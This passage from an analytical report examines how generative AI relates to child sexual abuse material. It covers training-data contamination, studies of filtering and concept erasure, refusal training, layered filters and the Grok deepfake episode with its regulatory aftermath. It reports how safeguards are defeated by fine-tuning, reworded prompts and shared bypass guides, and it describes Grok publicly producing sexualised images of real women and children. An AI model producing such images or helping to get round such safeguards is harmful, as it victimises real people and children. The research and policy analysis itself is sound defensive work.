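Amazon says it warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. In January 2026 it still said it lacked the necessary data. By April it had found at least some of that data. In a letter to the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) wrote that it had withdrawn the 1,093,671 mistaken reports and given NCMEC web addresses, where available, for the confirmed images. NCMEC also noted an improvement in the company's reporting in early 2026.

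In the meantime, the reports had misled the public, because companies ticked the single "Generative AI" checkbox on NCMEC's form both for new AI-made images and for old photographs in training data. In the first half of 2025, Amazon submitted 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with that box ticked. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images, but newspapers and politicians took the total as evidence of a flood of AI-generated CSAM. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies AI-generated CSAM, blames both organisations. She argues in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon could have explained its reports from the start, and that NCMEC should have a form that separates the cases.

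### Who may look

Most developers can't simply open a suspicious file and check. The US ban on possessing CSAM extends to viewing and searching for it, and most research institutions have no exemption. Exceptions in Canadian law allow C3P to verify images for others. In Britain, the IWF works under an agreement with the Crown Prosecution Service. Two researchers at Purdue University in Indiana can do such work because local police deputised them, and they do it in a secure room at a law enforcement facility.

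These restrictions protect victims by limiting who sees their images, but they also make contamination harder to discover. A researcher who suspects a problem needs a partner with legal authority to confirm it, and a company that searches its own data may find illegal files in its possession. Marcus Rogers, one of the Purdue researchers, told 404 Media that companies "just don't want to know". The law is also unclear about lists of links like LAION's, which didn't include the images themselves. In 2023, there was no precedent for who is responsible when a scraping tool collects illegal images.

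### Datasets that nobody else can see

Thiel could investigate LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. Most large developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to disclose. In January 2026, Google and OpenAI said they scan their training data and had reported potential CSAM from it. Meta said it scans but would not say whether it had found any. Anthropic said it scans and had not reported any from its training data.

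These answers can't be used to calculate a contamination rate. A company that reports nothing may have a clean dataset, or it may have searched with a short hash list and a strict threshold. Even the number of reports is uncertain. A senior NCMEC official said in January that companies other than Amazon had made only "a handful" of such reports in 2025, but NCMEC now counts more than 12,000. Its count doesn't include the size of the datasets or how the companies searched them.

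Secrecy also makes accusations hard to settle. A 2026 class action by victims of child sexual abuse accuses xAI of training Grok's image tools on real abuse images and videos, according to CyberScoop. The claim is unproven, and outsiders can't test it as Thiel tested LAION-5B. Thiel wants closed developers to make their datasets publicly auditable too. Publishing the datasets in full would let outsiders check the most, but it would risk spreading links to abuse images. In a more limited audit, an organisation such as C3P could compare the fingerprints of a company's training images with its own lists and publish the number of matches. This would miss abuse images not yet on the lists, and it would work only if the company handed over the fingerprints of everything it had used.

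## Does filtering training data stop a model from producing the material?

A developer could send the fingerprints of every training image to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, delete every match, and still release a model that produces child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The dataset would still contain ordinary photographs of children, often alongside adult pornography, and the model can combine what it learns from each, which is called concept combination.

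The same ability to combine concepts makes image generators useful, since it lets a model draw a hedgehog in a raincoat without having seen one. CSAM also combines two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. To stop a model from combining them, a developer has to remove at least one from the training data. Removing either also removes CSAM, since it contains both.

Developers disagree about whether to remove children or sexual content from training data. The Safety by Design guidelines recommend keeping the two apart, so that a dataset with adult sexual content contains no children. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* says the company screens its data to avoid training on sexual content involving minors or adults, but gives no error rate for the screening. In *NSFW Filtering*, a Hugging Face user, R2P2, quotes Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, as writing that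 "you can't have children and NSFW content in an open model". (NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means sexual content.) Stability AI removed the sexual content. One clear advantage of removing children instead is that "a person under 18" is much easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct".

### Can software find every child?

For years people recommended child filtering, the removal of images of children from training data, without knowing whether it worked. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025), presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, reports the first systematic test. The researchers included paintings and sculptures of children, and images showing only part of a child's body, because a model can learn from those too.

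The researchers first tested the filter by comparing more than 20 automated detectors on pictures that people had labelled by hand. Some detectors estimated ages from faces, some searched captions for words that refer to children, and some asked an image-processing model a question about the picture. The best caption-only method found 59% of the child images in one dataset, compared with 88% for the best image-only method. A combination of the two found 93.9%, the highest rate in the study, but also wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children.

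A developer who used this detector would discard a lot of harmless material. About 7% of the pictures in that dataset show a child, but the filter removed 27% of the dataset, or roughly three pictures without a child for every picture with one.

Filtering out images of children would also leave many of them in the dataset. Suppose a dataset has 2 billion images and 7% of them, or 140 million, show a child. A detector that misses 6% of those would leave in about 8.4 million. Checking all 2 billion images one after another would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method. A large company can run many computers in parallel, so the time is less of an obstacle than the missed images.

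### The test with glasses

The researchers could not lawfully test whether a filtered model produces CSAM, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Glasses, like nudity, change a person's appearance and can affect how old they seem.

The researchers trained image generators from scratch on two public datasets. CC3M has 2.3 million images of all kinds with tidy captions, and LAION-Face has 34.3 million images containing faces, with messy captions from the open web. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the images and another on those left after filtering to remove images of children, keeping the rest of the training the same. The models use the same architecture as Stable Diffusion 1 but were trained on a much smaller scale than any commercial generator.

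More than 1,100 people recruited online then rated, on a seven-point scale, how confident they were that each picture showed a child wearing glasses. At least three people rated each picture. A rating of "slightly confident" or higher counted as a success.

To turn these ratings into a measure of difficulty, let *r* be the chance that a single request succeeds. The request fails with probability 1 − *r*, and *n* independent requests all fail with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

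1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

and the researchers looked for the smallest *n* that brings it to 0.95. For a user who wrote requests by hand, the filtered CC3M model needed 12 queries and the filtered LAION-Face model 9. Twelve queries mean that (1 − *r*)^12 is about 0.05, so 1 − *r* is about 0.78 and *r* is about 0.22. Roughly one request in four or five worked.

Koltermann (2026) reports in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* that filtering added up to 10 queries to the effort required, which implies that the unfiltered CC3M model needed about two. Two queries correspond to a success rate of at least 78%, so filtering cut the rate by a factor of about 3.5.

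Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer might want success to take about 20 years. At ten seconds per picture, that is about 63 million pictures, and the success rate would have to be around one in 21 million. The filtered model's rate of 22% is far too high. The experiment left out that the provider of a closed service sees each of the 12 requests and can block the account, though a user can open several accounts.

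The researchers also simulated a user who uses software to search for better wording. This reduced the figures to 9 queries for CC3M and 7 for LAION-Face. These figures leave out the pictures generated during each search, which can number up to 200, so the gain is smaller than it looks. Automated search would help someone who wants many pictures more than someone who wants one.

The children in the filtered models' pictures also looked older. With hand-written requests, the average age raters estimated rose from about 7½ to about 15 on both datasets. Perhaps the detector misses teenagers more often than toddlers, so most of the children left in the training data are teenagers. The figure of 12 queries would be higher if it counted only pictures of young children, but a sexual image of a 15-year-old is also CSAM.

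### What fine-tuning does to the filter

Fine-tuning on a small set of ordinary pictures of children nearly erased the filter's effect. Afterwards, the CC3M model needed one more query than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model needed no more. The children in the generated images still looked somewhat older, at about 11 and 10 years on average.

Personalisation is a type of fine-tuning that trains a model to depict one particular person. In this test, the filter made no significant difference to whether the pictures showed a child wearing glasses or whether raters recognised the child. This was the smallest part of the study, with three child actors whom the models couldn't already depict and five raters from the research team, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is the most directly relevant to real victims, because offenders who target a child they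 know want that child's likeness, and filtering the training data doesn't remove pictures they already have.

These results on child filtering might only show that today's detectors are weak, so the researchers simulated a perfect filter. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon that first appeared in November 2022, after the model had been trained. No prompt they tried produced the creature. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of it, 87 of 100 outputs showed it wearing glasses.

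If the training data contains no pictures of a concept, prompting alone may well fail to produce it, so a much better detector could make filtering out images of children worthwhile for closed models. For open models, even a flawless filter didn't stop the concept from being produced, at least in this single test with a cartoon animal.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering offers limited protection to closed-weight models and none to open-weight ones. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) judge filtering less harshly in *Video Deepfake Abuse*. They accept that enough fine-tuning can always restore a missing ability, but argue that having to fine-tune first is a real barrier for casual users. This barrier protects an open model only until someone shares a fine-tuned copy, which others can use without doing the work themselves.

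### Mothers and playgrounds

A filter that removes pictures of children also removes whatever else is in those pictures. The researchers prompted their models for three harmless subjects that often appear with children: "mother", "woman" and "playground".

The filtered LAION-Face model was much worse at generating playgrounds. LAION-Face contains only pictures with faces, and most faces on a playground belong to children, so the filter probably left few playground pictures. On CC3M, where more than half the pictures have no people, the same filter had no significant effect on generating playgrounds.

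Mothers became easier to produce, but the women in the filtered models' "mother" pictures looked about 12 years older on CC3M and about 9 years older on LAION-Face. According to Koltermann, the unfiltered models had often shown mothers with babies, and the babies disappeared from the filtered models' pictures. Some of the filtered models also produced more paintings and other stylised pictures.

A gentler filter with fewer false positives repaired some of this damage but caused some of its own, including fewer playgrounds on CC3M. A standard measure of overall image quality barely changed. A developer who checks only that measure could therefore release a filtered model without noticing that the mothers it generates look a decade older. A larger dataset would preserve more playgrounds, but it wouldn't correct the skewed depiction of mothers, because the filter would still remove young mothers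 with babies more often than older women on their own.

### Image models where filtering seemed to work

The most drastic filter removes all images of people from the training data. Creţu and colleagues describe a model that Alex Nichol and others trained this way, and its makers could not get it to produce any images of people. A model that can't draw people can't draw CSAM, but few customers would want it, and nothing in the Pokémon test suggests that it would resist fine-tuning.

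Stable Diffusion 2, which Stability AI released in November 2022, is the best-known attempt to remove sexual content from training data. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company trained the model from scratch on part of LAION-5B, after filtering out explicit material with a classifier that scores how likely an image is to be unsafe. It used a strict threshold of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stable Diffusion 1 was trained on LAION data with much less curation.

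Kamachee and colleagues compared how people used generations of Stable Diffusion on Civitai, the model-sharing site. Their searches for sexual images returned 128 results for Stable Diffusion 2, more than 179,000 for Stable Diffusion 1, and more than 300,000 for SDXL, a later model whose developer appears to have resumed training on sexual content. Users had also uploaded 186 modified versions of Stable Diffusion 2 with a sexual tag, compared with 37,075 for Stable Diffusion 1.

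Most of this gap arose because people didn't use Stable Diffusion 2 much for anything. Kamachee and colleagues report that the ratio of sexual to non-sexual modified versions was 0.20 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.49 for Stable Diffusion 1. That works out at around 930 non-sexual versions of the newer model and about 76,000 of the older one. Stable Diffusion 2 therefore had about 200 times fewer sexual versions, but its ratio of sexual to non-sexual versions was only about two and a half times lower.

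On the other hand, the filter may partly explain the model's unpopularity. Users complained loudly that the model couldn't produce nudes, though they also complained about how it depicted celebrities and imitated artists. Kamachee and colleagues caution that changes in architecture and community taste may have contributed. The filter also didn't fully work, since later researchers still got sexually explicit pictures from version 2.1. The episode is decent evidence that removing sexual content makes a model less attractive for sexual uses, and it shows why a company might hesitate to do so again.

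A developer's statement that it filtered its training data doesn't establish that the filter worked, as Alibaba's open-weight Wan video models show. In one sentence of the Wan 2.1 technical report, the developers say they scored all training data for sexual content and filtered it. Kamachee and colleagues nevertheless found that people use the Wan models disproportionately for sexual video. Alibaba hasn't published its filtering threshold or error rates and didn't reply when the researchers asked, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter was too weak or users later trained the missing ability back in.

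### A controlled experiment from 2026

Comparisons of commercial models always leave this kind of doubt, because their makers change many things at once. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) changed only the data. They trained the same image generator several times on datasets in which between 0% and 9.6% of the pictures were unsafe. The "unsafe" label covered nudity, sexual content, violence, hate, weapons and other categories. They then generated 10,000 pictures with each model, 90% of them from prompts meant to elicit something unsafe, and evaluated the results with a classifier.

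| Unsafe images in training data | Unsafe images in output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering reduced unsafe output with no measurable loss of picture quality. It worked best for nudity and sexual content, where a model seems to need examples of what to draw, and had little effect on hate or self-harm, which depend more on context. But the model trained without unsafe pictures still produced an unsafe picture about one time in six.

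The filter may have missed some unsafe pictures, so the researchers rebuilt the dataset using only pictures that four different classifiers all rated safe. The rate still only fell to 13.6%. It rose to 23.1% when they trained on real web photographs instead of the synthetic pictures used until then. They conclude that the model was probably composing unsafe pictures out of safe parts, another case of concept combination. The 13.6% figure depends on the classifier used to measure it, and others gave rates from 9% to 19% for the same model.

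Fine-tuning the cleanest model on a small collection of attractive, entirely safe pictures undid some of the benefit, raising its unsafe rate from 16.6% to 25.3%. The researchers suspect that this training made the model more capable and its pictures more realistic, so it also became better at drawing what the filter was supposed to prevent. The model stayed safer than those trained on contaminated data, but by a smaller margin.

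Creţu and colleagues expect child filtering to work even less well on billions of images, because the filters would miss more children in absolute terms. They also point out that the model trained on the larger dataset needed fewer queries. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, however, the effect depended on the proportion of unsafe pictures rather than their number, and removing the same fraction was equally effective with 1 million pictures and with 8 million.

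The two results are compatible. Creţu and colleagues estimate that about 9,800 child images remained in CC3M after filtering, roughly 0.6% of the remaining images. In LAION-Face, where the same detector caught only 87% of child images, they estimate that about 519,000 remained, or roughly 2.1%. LAION-Face was larger but also had a higher proportion of missed images, so its size may not explain the difference. If proportion matters for children as well, 8.4 million missed images in a dataset of 2 billion are no worse than 9,800 in CC3M, and a better detector would help at any scale. Nobody has tested this for child filtering.

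### Removing knowledge from language models

The strongest results for data filtering come from text models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing material about biological threats from a language model's training data keeps the model from learning about them, even when someone later tries to teach it.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, software searched each document for terms typical of threat-related biology. The strict filter deleted every document with at least two such terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version sent flagged documents from the last phase to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing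 power as training.

The researchers then tested the models on exam questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Because a model can often guess the right option in a multiple-choice test (always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set), they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did no apparent damage to their general knowledge.

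The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, in up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the parameters. Earlier protections, which developers add after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted all 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly broke one of the protections the team used for comparison.

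O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or lets the model look it up, and that none of the defences they tried withstood this combined with fine-tuning. Their models are also small and less capable than others of the same size, and exam questions are only a rough measure of danger. They concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred can run thousands more. The difficulty of getting training text may hold an attacker back, since even the fairly harmless exam and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make.

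The evidence so far supports filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents, and that the effect grows with model size and survives hostile fine-tuning. The largest models tested had around 7 billion parameters, however, and the paper raises the possibility that much larger models could learn a dangerous skill from the few passages a filter misses. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still cites O'Brien and colleagues' work as the alternative to safety fine-tuning, which often suppresses an ability without removing it.

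### Why pictures may be harder than text

Child detectors miss more than keyword lists do, but the Pokémon test suggests that this is not the only reason filtering is harder for images than for text. The model in that test had seen no examples of the concept, yet it could still be made to produce it with little effort.

A better explanation may be how much a model has to relearn. Knowledge of biological threats consists of thousands of separate facts, and learning one doesn't give a language model the others. What a child looks like is closer to a single pattern. Once an image model has learned that pattern, it can use it in every picture, along with everything else it has learned about bodies, light and clothing.

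The specialist biology text a model would need to relearn filtered material is scarce and expensive to assemble, whereas pictures of children are common. The text filter could be crude because most writing has nothing to do with pathogens. It deleted 8% of the documents with no measurable loss in performance. Children, by contrast, appear in pictures of families, streets, schools and holidays.

O'Brien and colleagues guess that filtering text works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can develop without any particular document. Other teams had found that filtering out toxic language sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. The appearance of a child fits neither description well. It is knowledge, but imprecise and spread across a large part of the data, so success with biology text is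 weak grounds for expecting success with child filtering.

Filtering out sexual content might be more promising. Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering strongly reduces the nudity a model produces, and evidence from Stable Diffusion 2 suggests the same. A developer could also remove both children and sexual content, which none of these studies tried. A user would then have to restore two concepts instead of one.

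### How much can glasses tell us about abuse images?

Some of the findings don't depend on the stand-in and would be the same whatever the children in the pictures were wearing or doing. Creţu and colleagues measured the 93.9% on real pictures of children, and their fine-tuning restored the ability to depict children, which the filtering was meant to remove.

The figure of 12 queries may understate the difficulty of producing CSAM with a filtered model, for two reasons. First, glasses are a small object on the face and leave the rest of the child unchanged, while sexual conduct involves the whole body and often a second person, so a small model that manages glasses easily might still fail at it. Second, the unfiltered datasets presumably contained real pictures of children wearing glasses, so the unfiltered models may have been reproducing images in their training data. A model trained on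 data without CSAM would have to combine the concepts from the start and would probably need more than two attempts. However, commercial generators are much better at combining concepts than these small research models, which would make the task easier. Nobody knows which effect is larger, because testing it would mean producing CSAM, which is a crime.

For the same reason, Friedrich and colleagues warn against reading their unsafe rates as evidence about illegal content. Creţu and colleagues go somewhat further and argue that a low count is enough to call a defence inadequate, which seems fair if the count is treated as a strong warning rather than a measurement. They don't accept that a high count shows a defence is adequate, because offenders are patient, already break the law, and can share costs. Even a filter that raised the count for glasses from 12 to 12,000 would not prove that a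 model is safe to release.

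## What do changes to the trained model and filters on prompts and outputs add?

A developer who can't keep a concept out of the training data can still try to remove it from the finished model, teach the model to decline requests for it, or filter prompts and outputs. The first two methods change the model's parameters. Filters run outside the model and protect only the provider's own service.

### Concept erasure

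A diffusion model makes a picture by repeatedly predicting the noise in it and removing some. Let ε(*x*, *c*) be the noise the model predicts in picture *x* when the prompt is *c*, and ε(*x*) its prediction with no prompt. The difference, ε(*x*, *c*) − ε(*x*), is the effect of the prompt. Generators normally amplify this difference so that the picture fits the prompt better.

Concept erasure turns this difference against the unwanted concept. The developer keeps the original model fixed and trains a copy until its prediction for the concept is

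ε(*x*) − *η*[ε(*x*, *c*) − ε(*x*)]

where both predictions on the right come from the original and *η* is a number the developer chooses. If *η* is 0, the copy responds as if the user had never typed the words. A larger *η* pushes the picture away from the concept.

Gandikota and colleagues published this method in 2023. That year, Kumari and colleagues trained models to replace a specific concept with a broader one, so that a request for one painter's style produces an ordinary painting. Both methods take a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train a model from scratch, and many variants followed.

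Later tests were less encouraging. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) gives a harmless example, using a 2024 method on a model from which the developers had erased "Van Gogh style". When someone asked for a painting of a starry night, the model still produced one in Van Gogh's style. The training had changed how the model responded to certain words, but other words could still produce the style.

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested concept erasure more systematically and found that users can get round it with similar wording, with broader or narrower terms, or by combining the erased concept with other things. For instance, a model might still draw a taxi after its developer has erased "vehicle". Attributes meant for the erased object, such as its colour, could also turn up on something else in the picture.

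Erasing a concept also damages harmless abilities. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) reports that closely related concepts often disappear along with the target or come out distorted, and questions whether developers should rely on these methods in sensitive applications. This damage makes it hard to block the prompts that get round erasure. A developer who erases a wider range of wording blocks more of those prompts but does more damage to related concepts. For nudity, these include swimmers, classical statues and medical illustrations.

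The evidence is also somewhat dated. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compares 13 erasure methods on sexual and other unsafe content, including how well they resist hostile prompts and how they affect unrelated concepts. It tests all 13 on the same model, which makes the comparison fair, but that model is Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022. Erasure might work better or worse on the generators people use now.

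Erasing a concept from a trained model probably doesn't last once other people can train the model further. The model has already learned the concept and been steered away from it, whereas filtering the training data can keep a model from learning it. Fine-tuning quickly undoes protections of this kind in language models, and there is little reason to expect them to last longer in image models.

For CSAM, erasing only the combination of children and sexual content leaves the model able to recombine the two. The developer therefore also has to decide which of them to erase, much the same choice as with data filtering.

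### Teaching a model to refuse

Refusal training works on models that can reply in words. Developers collect abusive requests and harmless ones that sound similar, and write or select a good reply to each. They train the model to imitate these replies, then train it further on ratings that reward refusing the abusive requests and helping with the others.

A text-to-image model on its own can't refuse, because it turns any prompt into a picture. But many products put a chatbot in front of it. The chatbot reads the conversation and writes the prompt for the image model, so if the chatbot declines a request, the image model never runs.

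Refusal training makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests but doesn't guarantee that it will. A request that looks unlike the training examples may get through, and people who want abusive pictures have an incentive to keep rewording theirs. If developers train the model to refuse more readily, it also turns down more harmless requests, such as a parent's question about a child's rash.

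Providers also influence refusals through the system prompt, instructions that their software places before each conversation. It is separate from the model's parameters, and a provider can make it stricter or looser in minutes.

### Filters around the model

A prompt classifier scores each request before the model acts on it, and the service blocks requests that score above a threshold. This is fast and avoids the computation needed to generate a picture. But when the user has also uploaded a photograph, the text alone can fail to show whether the request is harmful. For example, "Change her outfit" is an ordinary request when a fashion designer uploads a drawing, but it may be harmful when a teenager uploads a classmate's portrait.

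An output classifier checks the finished picture, so a cleverly worded prompt alone doesn't defeat it. Its task is harder, though, because recognising CSAM requires estimating whether a person who may not exist looks under 18.

Providers rarely publish error rates for these filters, so the most useful figures come from research on similar detectors. The best child detector that Creţu and colleagues tested wrongly flagged about a third of the pictures without children. A developer cleaning a dataset might accept that error rate, but a product that refused so many harmless pictures would lose customers. A provider could instead block a picture only if a child detector and a nudity detector both flag it. That would prevent most of the false alarms, but the filter would miss any picture that either detector missed.

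Nudity and violence detectors are not very consistent either. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, one classifier rated about twice as many of a model's pictures unsafe as another did.

Hash checks on uploads solve a narrower problem much more reliably. They let the service block and report any known abuse image before the model can edit it. This matters because many of NCMEC's AI-linked reports involve someone using an AI tool on an existing abuse file. But hash checks don't protect a girl whose holiday photograph is uploaded for editing, because the photograph isn't on a list of known abuse images.

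To protect real people, a provider has to limit how users can edit photographs of them. Software can't tell from a picture whether the person consented, but the provider can avoid that question by refusing every edit that makes someone's clothing more revealing. This rule would frustrate swimwear shops and adults editing pictures of themselves, but it is far easier to enforce than one that depends on consent.

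### Why two filters may be little better than one

Suppose a service receives 100,000 abusive requests and has a prompt filter and an output filter that each miss 5% of abusive material. The prompt filter lets 5,000 through. If the output filter still misses 5% of the resulting pictures, 250 reach users, or 0.25% of the original requests.

That calculation multiplies 5% by 5%, which is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that a request that gets past the prompt filter is no more likely than any other to get past the output filter. In general,

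P(both miss) = P(prompt filter misses) × P(output filter misses, given that the prompt filter missed)

If the output filter misses 40% of the pictures from requests that the prompt filter let through, then 2,000 abusive pictures reach users, eight times as many. Each filter, measured on its own, could still have a 5% miss rate. If both filters miss exactly the same cases, the output filter adds nothing and 5,000 pictures reach users.

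Errors often overlap because the same cases are hard for both filters. A request for a "young woman" is ambiguous about age, and the resulting picture may be too. Developers may also have trained both filters on similar examples, leaving both weak on slang or languages that the examples didn't cover. A prompt filter and an output filter still examine different things, so their errors should overlap less than those of two prompt filters.

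Users make the overlap worse because they don't choose requests at random. Someone whose request fails tries another, and anyone who finds wording that works can share it. By the formula Creţu and colleagues used for their glasses test, a user facing a combined miss rate of 0.25% would need about 1,200 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. At 2% the user would need about 150, and at 5% about 60. The provider of a closed service can close the account long before then, so monitoring repeated attempts may help more than a slightly better classifier.

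Extra filters also add false alarms. Two filters that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests together block almost 2% if their errors are independent.

The gaps in different safeguards overlap most completely when the safeguards follow the same policy. If a company's policy allows its product to put strangers in bikinis, every filter that correctly applies that policy will let those pictures through.

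### What Grok allowed

The best-documented large-scale failure of deployed safeguards involves X's chatbot Grok. Its developer, xAI, introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025, according to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour*. That December, the company made image generation and editing available to all users.

X also put the editing tools inside the social network. A stranger could take an ordinary photograph from someone's post, alter it and circulate the result on the same site (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Users could also ask Grok's public account to alter a photograph. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes users asking the account to remove the clothes of women and children, put them in bikinis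 or place them in sexual positions. The account then posted the pictures publicly.

Interest rose sharply on 31 December, after Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users needed no technical skill to generate images, and Grok posted more than 4.4 million of them over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

### How many images were there?

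Early counts varied widely. The AI-detection company Copyleaks conservatively estimated about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gives this as a total for 24 hours, but TechSpot's headline reports thousands every hour. The hourly figure fits later evidence much better, since it works out at about 160,000 a day and Conger and colleagues later estimated 200,000.

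For that estimate, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. The reporters used one model to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, analysed a random sample of 20,000 images, including images of men and children. It classified 12,995 of the 20,000 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to the roughly 4.6 million images from the 11 days it studied, that gives about three million sexualised images.

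The same sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the Center estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few images, chance alone makes the total uncertain by about a fifth in either direction, giving a plausible range of 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, overstates this as "at least 23,000" CSAM images. The figure is an estimate rather than a minimum, and the Center's definition of "sexualised" included people in swimwear, so some of the images may not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

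AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) offers a partial check using a separate set of more than 20,000 images. In 53% of them, people wore very little, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the images as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. That is four times the Center's share for children, but it includes 18-year-olds and doesn't require the image to be sexual.

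It seems safe to say that Grok posted millions of sexualised images and that thousands of them showed children. The number of adults who had consented is unknown. The estimates also leave out everything people generated privately in Grok's app and on its website.

### What the company changed

On 8 January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. But a paywall only limits who can ask for a fake nude, so the tool may still make one for a paying user. The following week, X said it would stop its Grok account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing.

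Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new limits also didn't apply to the app or the website. X could evidently block many of these requests once it decided to, so the earlier flood resulted at least partly from a choice about what to allow.

Musk said in a post on 14 January that, with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". To enforce this rule, the software has to distinguish real people from imaginary ones and adults from teenagers, and it will sometimes make mistakes with both distinctions.

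In June, WIRED still found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly. In July, xAI sued a user, accusing them of bypassing Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026).

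### What regulators did, and where the cases stand

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in January. Other governments opened investigations, and the main European ones were still unfinished in the autumn.

The European Commission opened its case under the Digital Services Act on 26 January to investigate whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it submitted a risk report before doing so (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle, who treats the case as still open in December, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One had classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". She also cites reporting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

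In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom began investigating X on 12 January. By 3 February it had determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The case therefore covers X but not the separate Grok app. Ofcom has since narrowed the case to focus on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, and had not issued a provisional finding by then. It could fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

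French prosecutors are also pursuing individuals. Musk failed to appear for questioning in April. In May, prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, led by investigating judges, and asked the judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) describes a probe that extends well beyond Grok's pictures to alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data.

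In the United States, California's attorney general announced an investigation into Grok in January, according to MLex's *X Corp.'s Grok under investigation by California AG* (2026). The same month, 35 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia wrote to xAI. They asked the company to make Grok incapable of producing such images, delete existing ones, act against the users who made them, and let people on X decide whether Grok may edit their posts, according to the Oklahoma Attorney General's *Drummond demands xAI take action to protect children* (2026).

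Lawsuits followed in March. Three plaintiffs, two of them minors, filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against xAI in a federal court in California, and the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) accused the companies of violating the city's consumer-protection law.

Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, also under consumer law. According to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), Virginia alleges that Grok's published system prompt instructed it to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean someone is underage. The state also says the companies were slow to respond when users openly traded ways round the limits. If this is right, the safeguards were weak by design, and a better classifier alone would not have fixed them.

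The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replies that "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool and that it promptly tightened its protections. That may well describe some users, but it hardly explains the many images on X, where the tool complied when people asked for bikinis in plain words.

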